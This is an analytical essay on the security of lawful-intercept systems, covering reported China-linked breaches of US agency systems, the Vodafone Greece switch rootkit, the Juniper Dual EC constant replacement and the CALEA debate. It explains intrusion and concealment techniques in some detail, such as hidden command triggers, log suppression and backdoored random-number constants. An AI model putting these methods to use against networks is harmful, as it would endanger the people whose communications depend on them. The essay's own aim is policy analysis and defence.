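On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for recent intrusions into "sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI", as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) lists three systems: an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse publicly available information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and a system at the Agriculture Department.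 None of them is the wiretap network at issue in the spring.

*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already confirmed the first of these breaches in November. The National Crime Information Center is a shared database that police forces across the country use to look up wanted people, missing persons and stolen property, according to *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It also lists outstanding warrants, so a fugitive could learn from it that the police want him. None of the published descriptions includes pen-register returns or wiretap orders.

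The hackers reportedly used Artex, an open-source AI tool. A Chinese engineer released it for cyber defence in the summer of 2026, and others adapted it for attacks. The February intruders therefore could not have used the public version. Microsoft said on 25 November that Salt Typhoon was among the groups using Artex, but this does not show that Salt Typhoon entered any of the three systems. Officials told the Times they were now "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out the intrusions. By that evening none of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible, and a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, accused unnamed parties of using cyber security issues "to smear China". AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that CISA declined to comment.

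The February breach is also easy to confuse with a theft of FBI data that September, when a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's job site and allegedly stole information on every employee. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, counts the September breach as the bureau's first of the year and the November intrusion as its second, leaving out February's. The data stolen in September identified analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*. The system breached in February, by contrast, held information about the people under surveillance.

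### What a foreign service learns from a target list

A foreign intelligence service knows which phones and email accounts its own agents use, so it can look for them on a stolen list even if it cannot tell whose the other entries are. If one appears, the service learns that the FBI is investigating that agent, without hearing any calls. Recordings would add less than one might expect, since the agent can tell the service what was said.

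An intelligence service that learns whom the FBI is investigating can act before the FBI does. Suspects who know about an investigation can "take steps to destroy information, get people out of the country", a former official told the Washington Post after the Google story. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who heads threat intelligence at the security firm Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a service can use such data to decide whom to cut ties with or bring home. He thought the data would interest Russia as much as China. GigaLaw's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Breach Three Major U.S. Telecoms* (2024) reports that US officials said the breach of the carriers, too, was probably aimed in part at finding the Chinese targets of American surveillance.

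If the list includes the date on which surveillance began, the service can also work back to the meeting or message that probably exposed the agent, and stop using that method with others. The Google database would have suited this kind of study because it held years of orders. Pen-register returns reveal more, because they list everyone the target called and everyone who called the target. They show the service how much of its network is visible to the FBI, including a courier or source who is not yet under surveillance but whose number the FBI now has.

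An agent's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because the FBI can follow someone without monitoring their phone, and the order may be held by another company or on a classified network. An intelligence service that relaxed its precautions because it found nothing at Google would have been taking a risk.

A foreign intelligence service that finds its agent on a list of FBI surveillance targets can leave the agent in place and let the FBI listen to a prepared story. Once the FBI learns that a list has leaked, it has to doubt what it has collected from those targets since the break-in, which is one reason to find out exactly which entries the intruders read. In the Google case, that information was in logs that belonged to a private company, which is why the reported dispute over them mattered.

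### The carrier, the supplier and the agency

CALEA's safeguards on activating a wiretap do not protect the data after the carrier delivers it. A carrier with flawless security would still have sent its pen-register returns to the system that the intruders entered in February. Encrypting the data in transit would not have protected it there, because investigators must be able to read it when it arrives.

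An agency's copy of surveillance records can reveal more to an intruder than a carrier's. The agency collects returns from all the carriers it serves with orders and may keep them long after a tap has ended, so a single intrusion can expose targets on all of their networks. Government stores of incident reports from AI labs would concentrate information in a similar way. How much the February intrusion exposed depends on how much of the FBI's data the system held, which nobody has said publicly. If American carriers follow the Cisco model, the intruders could not have started a tap from that system.

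Outside suppliers stand between the carriers and the FBI, which needs them to connect its networks. An intruder inside a supplier may reach the FBI over a link that the FBI has reason to trust. Michael Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that this was "the same playbook" as in 2024, now applied to the FBI's end of the wiretap infrastructure. The comparison fairly describes the route, because Salt Typhoon also moved between carriers over trusted connections, but it is not evidence that the same people were responsible.

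The FBI noticed the abnormal logs itself, whereas most of the hacked carriers did not detect their own breaches. The bureau may find breaches harder to detect in future. Current and former officials told CNN that its capacity to respond to cyberattacks had shrunk after its director, Kash Patel, pushed out some of the senior officials who ran its information technology and experts who had overseen its response to Salt Typhoon.

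## Built-in access taken over by others: Vodafone Greece and Juniper

No public evidence shows that the intruders at the American carriers ran their own wiretaps, but intruders in Greece did in 2004 and 2005, using an intercept function already in Vodafone Greece's switches. In 2012 someone replaced a single constant in the firewall software of Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer, and so turned a suspected weakness to their own use. Outsiders know a good deal about the technical side of both cases because a Greek parliamentary committee took testimony from the companies involved and anyone with a copy of Juniper's software could analyze it.

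### A tapping function without its control software

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, upgraded the software on its Ericsson telephone switches. The new release included code for wiretapping. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) uses hundreds of pages of the committee's depositions to reconstruct what followed.

Ericsson's intercept system has two parts. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) runs in the switch and copies a tapped call to a second phone line. The operator's staff enter court orders in a program called the interception management system (IMS). The IMS keeps a list of the taps that staff have requested, and the RES keeps a list of the taps that are running, so an audit can compare the two.

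Vodafone had the RES but not the IMS, which Ericsson sold as an option. Vodafone had little reason to buy it, because Greece had no legal framework for such taps. The Greek newspaper Kathimerini reported, in an investigation that Neos Kosmos published in English, that ministers had been discussing a framework with the mobile operators since December 2003, under heavy American pressure before the Athens Olympics. The necessary decree did not take effect until 10 March 2005. The tapping code had therefore reached Vodafone's network, through a routine upgrade, before Greek law provided for its use.

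An intruder who could operate the RES directly could copy any subscriber's calls, and without the IMS, Vodafone had no list of requests to check the taps against. The intruders also kept their taps off the switch's official list, so even with the IMS, Vodafone might have found nothing by comparing the two lists.

### How the intruders hid the taps

The intruders installed their software in three telephone exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Games opened on 13 August. Ericsson's switches can run for decades without a restart, so technicians must be able to change the software while it is running. The program consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area for corrections. A patch replaces one instruction in a block with a jump to the spare area, which holds the new code. The intruders patched 29 blocks this way. Investigators later reconstructed the code,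 which came to about 6,500 lines.

Whenever a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch set up the same kind of connection as for a lawful wiretap, but sent the copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, known as shadow phones. The switch also sent the shadow phones text messages with the location of the call. The intruders tapped more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of calls the intruders listened to is unknown.

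The software stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory and didn't register them with the rest of the system. It also altered the command that lists active blocks to hide the ones involved in interception. Before patching a block, technicians normally verify its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone has modified the contents. Vodafone's technicians noticed nothing, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect the intruders had falsified the checksums too.

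The intruders also needed a way back into the switch to update the list of numbers. ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, found that they had changed how the switch read its operators' commands. Typing six spaces after a harmless command unlocked the intercept commands and turned off both the transaction log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off. Software that modifies an operating system and hides itself is called a rootkit. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a telephone switch.

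### A fault, a discovery and lost evidence

On 24 January 2005 the intruders made a mistake while updating their software, and text messages from another operator's customers stopped arriving. The switch generated failure reports, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

Ericsson's engineers began with the memory dumps, the complete copies of its programs and data that a switch makes at regular intervals. The intruders had disguised what operators saw on screen but had left their code and list of numbers in the dumps, where the engineers found both. The companies had kept older dumps for months before anyone had a reason to examine them, and from these the engineers could also work out when the taps had been active and who had called whom.

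Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He told the government on 10 March. If he had left the software running and gone to the police, they could have tried to locate the shadow phones while the intruders were still using them.

Prevelakis and Spinellis think that shutting down the software almost certainly alerted the intruders. But in their own timeline, the shadow phones made no calls from 4 March onward, three days before the technicians isolated the software. The phones mainly received calls, so a lack of outgoing ones proves little, but somebody at one of the companies may have warned the intruders beforehand.

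Vodafone lost other evidence through routine procedures. It kept the exchanges' transaction logs for only five days, to save space for billing records. In July 2005, during the investigation, it upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade erased their access logs, and the company had no backups. Vodafone also destroyed one exchange's visitor books when their six-month retention period ended. The books would have been useful because a state report found that the last person to access that exchange before the text messages failed had used a visitor's badge.

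Although the police could have seized the equipment, they interviewed employees instead, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network. In December 2006, ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million.

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias's order, Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found hanged in his flat. He had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software. Prosecutors closed the case in 2006 after finding no sign of a crime against him, although they considered the death causally linked to the wiretapping. His family believes that somebody killed him. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), noted that his involvement in the affair had not been established. According to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*, the court ordered Greece to pay his relatives €50,000 because the investigation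 had been incomplete. The Press Project reported that a third Greek investigation later deemed the death a murder.

### Who tapped the Greek government?

Several suspects seemed plausible in 2007. Intracom, an Athens company, had written much of Ericsson's switch software under contract, and one of the hacked exchanges was on Intracom's main campus. A Vodafone employee could have let the intruders in. Some people suspected American intelligence. ADAE concluded in 2006 that help from Vodafone insiders had been "absolutely necessary" at certain stages, but Prevelakis and Spinellis thought intruders could have done everything remotely.

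The best evidence to emerge since then links the shadow phones to the US embassy. Investigators traced four of the phones to a shop in Piraeus. In 2011, ADAE found that a SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to an account, linked one of the four to the embassy. Accounts differ on whether the embassy's card had been in the shadow phone or the shadow phone's card in an embassy phone. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that investigators traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy involving the phone. The shop's manager identified the buyer as the wife of William Basil, a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy.

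In February 2015 a Greek magistrate issued a warrant for Basil's arrest on charges that included espionage. He had already left the country, and The Intercept considered his extradition extremely unlikely. The prosecutor Maria-Sophia Vaitsi also proposed indicting him, but asked that he and his wife be exempted from the phone-tapping charges, according to Greek Reporter.

The Intercept also quotes a former senior US intelligence official who said he was involved in the operation. He said the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American electronic espionage, installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to protect the Olympics. He said the agency promised to remove them afterwards, but left them in place and secretly turned them back on. His account fits ADAE's finding that someone removed part of the software on 28 September 2004 and implanted new software less than a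 week later. According to NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the agency hacked "Greek communications providers" to prepare for the Games, but the published extracts don't name Vodafone. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

The phone trail is good evidence that somebody at the embassy was involved. The claim that Greece first approved the taps has weaker support, because it comes only from anonymous sources. Besides the American official, The Intercept cites unnamed Greek sources who said the government had agreed to a request from US officials to activate the intercept function secretly. A former member of the Greek government, asked about the American official's account, told Kathimerini only that it made sense. If the claim is true, Greek ministers agreed to a secret use of their phone network and an ally then used the same access to listen to them.

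### How a constant can work as a lock

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations use these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. One part of the code was a hidden password that let an intruder log in as an administrator. The other part let someone who had recorded VPN traffic decrypt it.

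Juniper gave few details, so outside researchers compared the patched software with the old version. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) records the messages they exchanged. By the next day, one of them had noticed that an altered value belonged to a self-test for a random-number generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues then reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions spanning nearly ten years (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

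Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a device makes them from random numbers produced by a generator. The generator is a program that stores a secret number called its state. It uses the state to compute an output for the device and a new state for the next round. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later outputs and the keys made from them.

The generator in ScreenOS was Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. It uses two public constants, P and Q. Each is a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to work back from the result to the number. In simplified form, if the current state is s, the generator does the following:

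- it outputs s × Q;
- it takes s × P as its next state.

P and Q should have no known relation, but a dishonest designer can pick a secret number d and choose the constants so that P = d × Q. When he sees an output, s × Q, he can multiply it by d to get s × P, the generator's next state, without finding s. Everyone else can see P and Q but cannot calculate d from them. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out this possibility in 2007.

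Dual EC leaves two bytes off each 32-byte output. An eavesdropper who receives the other 30 has to try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing two, which takes a computer little time.

### Two safeguards that failed

Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in version 6.2, released in October 2008. When the generator came under suspicion in 2013, the company told customers that ScreenOS had two safeguards.

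Juniper used its own Q instead of the one in the federal standard. This protects customers only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q.

The other was that the firewall fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, which would disguise it. A programming error prevented this. Two routines shared one counter, and the routine that ran Dual EC left the counter at the value that meant X9.31 had finished. X9.31 therefore never ran, and the firewall used the raw Dual EC output that was still in memory. Several experienced researchers had looked for a bug in the same routine and missed the error before Willem Pinckaers found it. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use had also missed it. Cryptography Engineering (2015), the blog of the cryptographer Matthew Green, explained that a leak of about 30 raw bytes makes everything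 the generator produces afterwards predictable.

The firewall leaked those bytes whenever it set up a VPN connection. Each side begins by sending the other a nonce, a random number used once, which an eavesdropper can read. Juniper's earlier nonces were 20 bytes long, and the attack needs at least 26. Version 6.2 lengthened them to 32 bytes, though Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20. It also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers for the same connection, so an eavesdropper could often decrypt a connection using only a recording of it.

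To test this, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a Q for which they knew the d. They set up three common types of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its recorded packets. Some connections would have withstood the attack, including those of an older type protected by a strong shared password, but many organisations use weak passwords.

So many convenient changes in one release may look deliberate. Checkoway and colleagues believe that Juniper's own engineers made them, but could not tell why from the software.

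### The replacement of the constant

Sometime before August 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with one of his own. He also changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the firewall would accept the new constant. Juniper's 2008 release had already put everything else he needed in place.

Until then, only someone who knew the d for Juniper's Q, if anyone did, could have decrypted the traffic, whereas afterwards it took the d for the new Q, which presumably the intruder knew. The generator's numbers looked as random as before, so neither customers nor testers could have noticed the change by examining the output. Juniper itself distributed the altered constant in official releases for more than three years.

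According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the intruders stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper discovered the theft but took it for ordinary industrial espionage, and did not notice that the intruders soon returned and altered the code on a server where the company prepared new releases. Bloomberg attributes the attack to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

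This attribution is better supported than most anonymous ones. However, Bloomberg reported that the hackers added the hidden password in 2014, while Checkoway and colleagues date the first release containing it to April 2013. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

Juniper first restored its original Q, which shut out the intruder but also restored access for anyone who held the original key. The intruder could still decrypt any traffic recorded before the repair. Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether this had happened to them, and by 2021 no victim other than Juniper had been publicly identified. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

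### What is known about the NSA's part

The NSA designed Dual EC, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security requirements for federal computer systems, included it in a standard in 2006. In September 2013, the New York Times reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness into a 2006 standard. The article did not name Dual EC, but no other obvious candidate fits its description. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. Reuters reported that the NSA had also paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. The NSA has not confirmed that the weakness was intentional, but there is strong evidence that it was.

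The evidence about Juniper's firewalls is much weaker. If the NSA held a key to Dual EC, the key would have matched the Q in the federal standard, but Juniper used its own Q. To read Juniper's traffic through Dual EC, the agency would have had to influence or learn how Juniper chose that Q, and no public evidence shows that it did.

A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected weakness, but the company agreed in order to keep a large customer. This would explain why Juniper used a slow and distrusted generator, but not where its Q came from. The Pentagon would not discuss its relationship with the company. In 2018 the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not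 find it.

No statute required Juniper to use Dual EC. According to Bloomberg, the pressure came from a customer, and Juniper could have refused, though it would have lost some contracts. Juniper's firewalls are therefore at most a loose example of a mandated access point. They more closely resemble exceptional access, a built-in means for a government to read data that is otherwise protected, usually by encryption. Checkoway and colleagues argue that Dual EC was in effect such a system, whatever Juniper intended.

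### Switching on a function and changing its key

The intruders in Athens activated a dormant function that would copy calls for anyone who could operate it, so they had to gain, keep and hide control of the switch. That took thousands of lines of code and repeated visits, one of which exposed them after less than six months. They also had to give the switch a list of phones to tap, which identified the victims once Ericsson found it.

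The intruder at Juniper took over a capability by changing its key. After that, the intruder needed only to record traffic somewhere along its route, without returning to Juniper's network or logging in to any customer's firewall. Every connection that used the generator was potentially readable, so the firewalls held no list of targets.

Different precautions would have helped Vodafone and Juniper. Vodafone could have asked Ericsson to leave out the tapping code until Greek law provided for its use, and could have regularly examined the memory dumps. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports that the security researcher Steven Bellovin drew a similar lesson about the importance of logging and process. Juniper could have published how it generated its Q and checked each finished release against that value. A digital signature would not have been enough, because the intruder made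 his change before the company completed the release.

Checkoway and colleagues note that debates about exceptional access usually concern whether a government can keep its key secret, but in Juniper's case an intruder didn't need to steal a key, because he could change the product to work with his own. They add that an intruder who starts with a product that has no such mechanism must usually make much larger changes, which are easier to detect. The danger of an intruder substituting his own key would also apply to keys that control AI chips.

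The Greek case only partly supports this. The intruders wrote 6,500 lines of code even though the tapping function was already there, most likely because they had to hide their use of it. They would presumably have had to write even more if the function had not been built in.

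## Whether the wiretap mandate was to blame

In Athens the intruders used a wiretap function that the manufacturer had built into the switch. When the news about Salt Typhoon broke, many people assumed that much the same had happened in the United States. Reason (2024) quotes Joe Mullin and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as writing that the carriers' path for law enforcement was "apparently compromised and used by China-backed hackers". EPIC (2025) said without qualification that the hack had succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required carriers to create.

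Taken literally, this means that CALEA gave the hackers their way in, and the public evidence counts against that. The evidence gives some support to a more modest claim, that CALEA made some of what they stole easier to find and copy, however they got in.

### The argument against built-in access

In *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024), Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security at Tufts University, traces warnings about the law back to 1994, the year it passed. That year David Farber, later the FCC's chief technologist, told a House subcommittee that rewriting the most complex parts of the phone system's software within three years could make the whole network less reliable. In 1997 three civil liberties groups, including EFF and EPIC, objected to putting CALEA into effect before the industry had settled its security procedures. When the FBI later sought to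 extend the law to internet telephony, Landau called the plan a national security risk in *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (2005).

Landau and two other computer scientists, Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, also made an argument about incentives. A phone company doesn't need wiretap software to run its service, so it is unlikely to pay for software of very high quality. Few well-meaning outsiders get to inspect the code. Foreign spies and organised criminals have the strongest motive to study it, and they keep what they find to themselves. This argument is better than the general complaint that all software has bugs, because it gives a reason to expect more bugs in wiretap software.

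All three were among the fifteen specialists who wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the best-known statement of the case. It mainly concerned exceptional access to encrypted data, which the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were then demanding. It described three general problems.

Exceptional access conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of making a new key for each exchange and destroying it afterwards. Someone who breaks into a service that works this way cannot read last year's messages. But if the police may later want those messages, somebody has to keep a means of reading them. The usual proposal is to encrypt each message key a second time, under a key that a trusted body holds. Anyone who steals that body's key can read everything it ever protected. In many modern systems they could also forge messages,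 because the key that encrypts a message also proves who sent it.

The access also makes a system more complex, and each new feature can interact with others and create flaws. Intercept features are harder to test because the police use them in secret. Finally, the credentials that open the system become an attractive target. Engineers would normally keep them offline or split them among several holders, but neither is practical when police want quick access.

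Forward secrecy has little bearing on ordinary phone calls, which a carrier can already listen to. The concerns about complexity and concentration do apply to CALEA, but Abelson and colleagues considered phone wiretaps more manageable than access to encrypted apps, because carriers use similar technologies and are more likely to have the resources to deal with new flaws. If the wiretap systems did contribute to the Salt Typhoon breach, the argument failed to predict it only in the sense that its proponents thought phone wiretaps carried less risk than access to encrypted apps.

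Schneier (2024) makes the argument more briefly in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*: the technology cannot distinguish good users from bad ones. This needs qualifying, because a router does check a user's credentials, but it cannot detect whether the user stole them.

Landau argues that several changes since 1994 have made wiretap records easier to steal, though she stresses that carriers have disclosed no technical details:

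- Carriers may now deliver intercepted data over the internet, where they once used leased lines that were easier to secure.
- Software does much of the work that employees used to do, and hacking a system is easier than corrupting an insider.
- A mobile carrier's main subscriber database also records whether a customer is under a wiretap order, so that other networks can start the tap when the customer roams.
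- Specialist firms now stand between many carriers and the agencies.

Section 105 requires an employee to approve each tap, but this offers little protection once an intruder controls the software that carries out the approval.

Blaze made a similar case to a House committee in April 2025. CALEA's requirements had changed little in three decades, he said, while the networks that had to implement them had changed radically. This had greatly expanded the attack surface, the points at which an intruder could try to enter or misuse a system. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable".

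Part of this argument would hold even without a wiretap law. Connecting the phone network to the internet also exposed billing systems and ordinary switches. Landau cites a teenager who hacked a phone switch in Massachusetts in 1997 and cut off communications at Worcester's airport for six hours. He didn't need a wiretap function because the switch required no login.

### What tests of the equipment found

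Researchers have also found flaws in actual intercept systems. In 2005 Blaze and his students showed that they could make a pen register record the wrong numbers and trick a wiretap into treating a call in progress as finished. Those flaws would help a suspect evade surveillance more than they would help a spy conduct it. Landau considers it worse that the standard for CALEA-compliant switches did not require authentication for access to the two channels that carry metadata and content to the agency.

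Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, examined the Cisco design in 2010. He chose it because Cisco was, as far as he knew, the only manufacturer to have published its intercept architecture. Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010) reports that he found six weaknesses. None was serious alone, but an attacker could combine them:

1. The system used a common protocol for managing network equipment, and an attacker could find a valid username and password by trying many combinations.
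2. The attacker could then send the router a forged request for a tap, which it would accept as genuine.
3. The router could send the copied traffic, unencrypted, to any address.
4. The system kept no audit trail that would reveal the tap.

Cisco's designers had called for logging and auditing in a paper six years earlier, so the lack of an audit trail shows that a product can omit a safeguard included in its design. Cisco told Route Fifty that it had corrected the problems in its products. Abelson and colleagues add that several European carriers had deployed insecure versions.

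Both sides can use Cross's study. It shows that a major manufacturer built a wiretap interface that outsiders could probably have abused. It also shows that publishing a design lets people find and fix its flaws, as Cisco said it had hoped. In his summary of his talk, *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), Cross says the danger arises if a system is poorly designed, implemented or managed. He could not assess other manufacturers' systems because they were secret. No public evidence connects the flaws he found to Salt Typhoon.

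In 2011 Dickie George, a former technical director for information assurance at the NSA, told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Manufacturers had submitted the switches for testing so that the Defense Department could use them.

George was well placed to know, and he had no obvious reason to embarrass the manufacturers. But the account does not specify how many switches were involved, how serious the problems were, or whether they were in the wiretap functions. Complex equipment often fails a demanding test, so a fair comparison would need similar switches without those functions. *Keys under doormats* repeats the finding, but Landau co-wrote it, so its source is probably the same account.

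The FCC, which enforces CALEA, does not appear to have run such tests. Landau met its staff in 2011 to ask whether they checked how an attacker might misuse a compliant switch. By her account, they did not understand the question for most of the meeting, and near the end they exclaimed that they had never thought about it. This is one participant's recollection, but it is consistent with Crystal Morin's complaint in 2024 that CALEA sets no minimum cyber standards.

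### How much the way in had to do with CALEA

In November 2024 Landau wrote that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA. She suggested that the hackers might first have compromised one of the firms that handle wiretaps for several carriers. Schneier had inferred something similar from the wording of the first newspaper report. Both were guesses made with little information, and nothing published since has confirmed them.

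On 3 December, however, a senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were not necessarily where the hackers had entered in every case, according to Nextgov/FCW. At two carriers, they had reached the CALEA system from elsewhere in the network. The flaws that the agencies later described, such as unpatched routers and default passwords, have no connection with wiretapping, and hackers could have used them against a phone company in a country with no intercept law.

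Two carriers are a minority of the nine known victims, so the official's wording leaves open the possibility that the hackers entered another one through its wiretap system. But nobody has produced an example. EPIC published its flat statement about the cause three months after this briefing and gave no evidence to counter what the official said.

CALEA therefore probably did not give the hackers their initial access. Critics can reply that how intruders get in matters less than what they find inside, and the same FBI official's account supports that argument, since the hackers did go on to the wiretap systems.

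### The 2022 report on network weaknesses

A report that CISA commissioned in 2022, and that came to light in November 2026, suggests that American phone networks were insecure regardless of the wiretap mandate. Gallagher reports that its 111 pages describe "major structural vulnerabilities" and warn that foreigners could readily compromise the networks from anywhere in the world. EPIC requested the report in 2024, sued for it in 2025 and eventually received a redacted copy.

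Much of the report concerns the signalling protocol SS7, whose designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would connect to it. An attacker who gets access through any one of them can therefore send requests that other carriers may accept as genuine. This weakness is older than CALEA, so the law did not cause it. The report is good evidence that foreign spies could exploit American phone networks even without the wiretap mandate.

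Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for reconnaissance, not entry, so flaws in SS7 do not explain how the hackers got in. Fixing SS7 completely would still have left the routers unpatched.

CISA had declined to adopt the recommendations, saying the report made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. The CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said that the report contained nothing new and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. The point about SS7 is a partial answer at best because, according to EPIC, the report also covers weaknesses in Diameter, a newer signalling protocol that 4G networks use.

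Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the report, gave another reason for its suppression. He said his superiors feared that its criticism of the carriers and its call for more regulation would damage CISA's relationship with those companies. CISA declined to comment. Briggs is not a neutral witness, since he had argued for publication and lost his job in the 2025 federal cuts, but he could have heard the explanation directly.

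Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That seems optimistic. CISA had shared the report with some members of Congress and their staff, as EPIC notes, and Wyden's office received a briefing in 2023. If the campaign began one to two years before its discovery in 2024, the hackers may have been inside some networks within months of the report's completion. General rules on patching and passwords could have limited the damage, but Congress would have had to pass them unusually fast.

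### What the hackers could have taken without CALEA

The hackers obtained call records, some people's private calls and texts, and information subject to court-ordered requests. We can judge CALEA's role in each theft by imagining that Congress had never passed it but everything else had stayed the same. The hackers would still have got in through badly maintained routers. Courts would still have issued wiretap orders, and older statutes would still have required carriers to help carry them out.

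The call records would almost certainly have been exposed even without CALEA, because carriers create them to bill customers, settle accounts with one another and run their networks. A senior FBI official said the hack had given Salt Typhoon unprecedented access to records of whom Americans communicate with, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). CALEA therefore had almost nothing to do with most of the theft, measured by volume. A different mandate may have played a small part. The FCC has long required carriers to keep billing records of toll calls for eighteen months, partly to help investigators, and without that rule a carrier might delete some of them sooner.

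The mandate's role in the theft of private calls and texts is harder to judge. There is no sign that any court had ordered taps on presidential candidates or their staff, so lawful taps had presumably not collected their calls. If so, the hackers could not have found recordings in the wiretap system and must have copied the traffic themselves, either with an ordinary router function such as traffic mirroring or by starting their own tap.

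The government has not said whether the hackers mirrored network traffic or started false wiretaps. They could have mirrored traffic without CALEA, but starting a tap would have used a capability that exists because of the law and is convenient for picking a single person's calls out of a busy network. Mirroring is the better guess, because the 2025 advisory describes it and does not describe false taps. Even without CALEA, the hackers could probably have obtained some of this material, perhaps with more work.

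CALEA matters most for the information about court orders. Some of that information would exist without CALEA, because a carrier has to record which phone it is tapping for the police. Before CALEA, phone companies kept databases of their taps at work centres, with a few centres in each city. Landau writes that a hacker named Kevin Poulsen got into the databases of PacBell, a Californian phone company. Google also had a database of surveillance orders, although CALEA exempts services like its email.

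CALEA probably increased how much of this information an intruder could reach at once. It led carriers to build permanent systems for handling orders, and Landau argues that these are more centralised than the old ones. Poulsen's break-in exposed the taps of one regional company, while a hacker inside the equivalent system at a national carrier could see orders from across the country. Mergers and ordinary computerisation would have caused some of this concentration even without the law.

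How much CALEA contributed to this loss also depends on what the hackers took, which the FBI and CISA left vague. If they took only old billing records, CALEA is barely relevant even here, but if they took a current target list, the law probably made the loss larger. This was the smallest of the three thefts and possibly the most damaging, and Landau compared it to putting the Soviet spy Kim Philby in charge of the FBI's Russian counterintelligence.

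### Can the access be made safe?

CALEA could still be worth keeping even if it made the breach worse. Police rely on wiretaps in drug investigations, and the FBI uses them to watch foreign spies. John Ackerly, a technology adviser in George W. Bush's White House who now heads a data security firm, told Nextgov that the vast majority of requests are "trying to keep us safe". He wanted tighter security standards for the access and did not propose removing it.

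Abelson and colleagues answer that the police have exaggerated what they would lose. They cite a 1992 warning from an FBI unit that within three years at most 40 per cent of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. This did not happen. But Congress passed CALEA two years after the warning, and the law may be one reason the taps kept working, which weakens the example.

Investigators have an alternative called lawful hacking, which means using existing flaws in a suspect's device under a court's authority. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said on a Lawfare podcast that he was once sceptical of it but now found it more robust than he had thought. Lawful hacking adds no new access to everyone else's phones. But it depends on unrepaired flaws, which gives the government a reason to leave them that way, and it takes more effort for each suspect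 than a request to a carrier.

Comey argued that because hackers will exploit any weakness, engineers should deal with the risks of access while designing a product rather than patch in an intercept function later. This is sensible, but CALEA was also meant to have access designed in from the start. Cisco's engineers thought carefully about security and still produced a system with six weaknesses.

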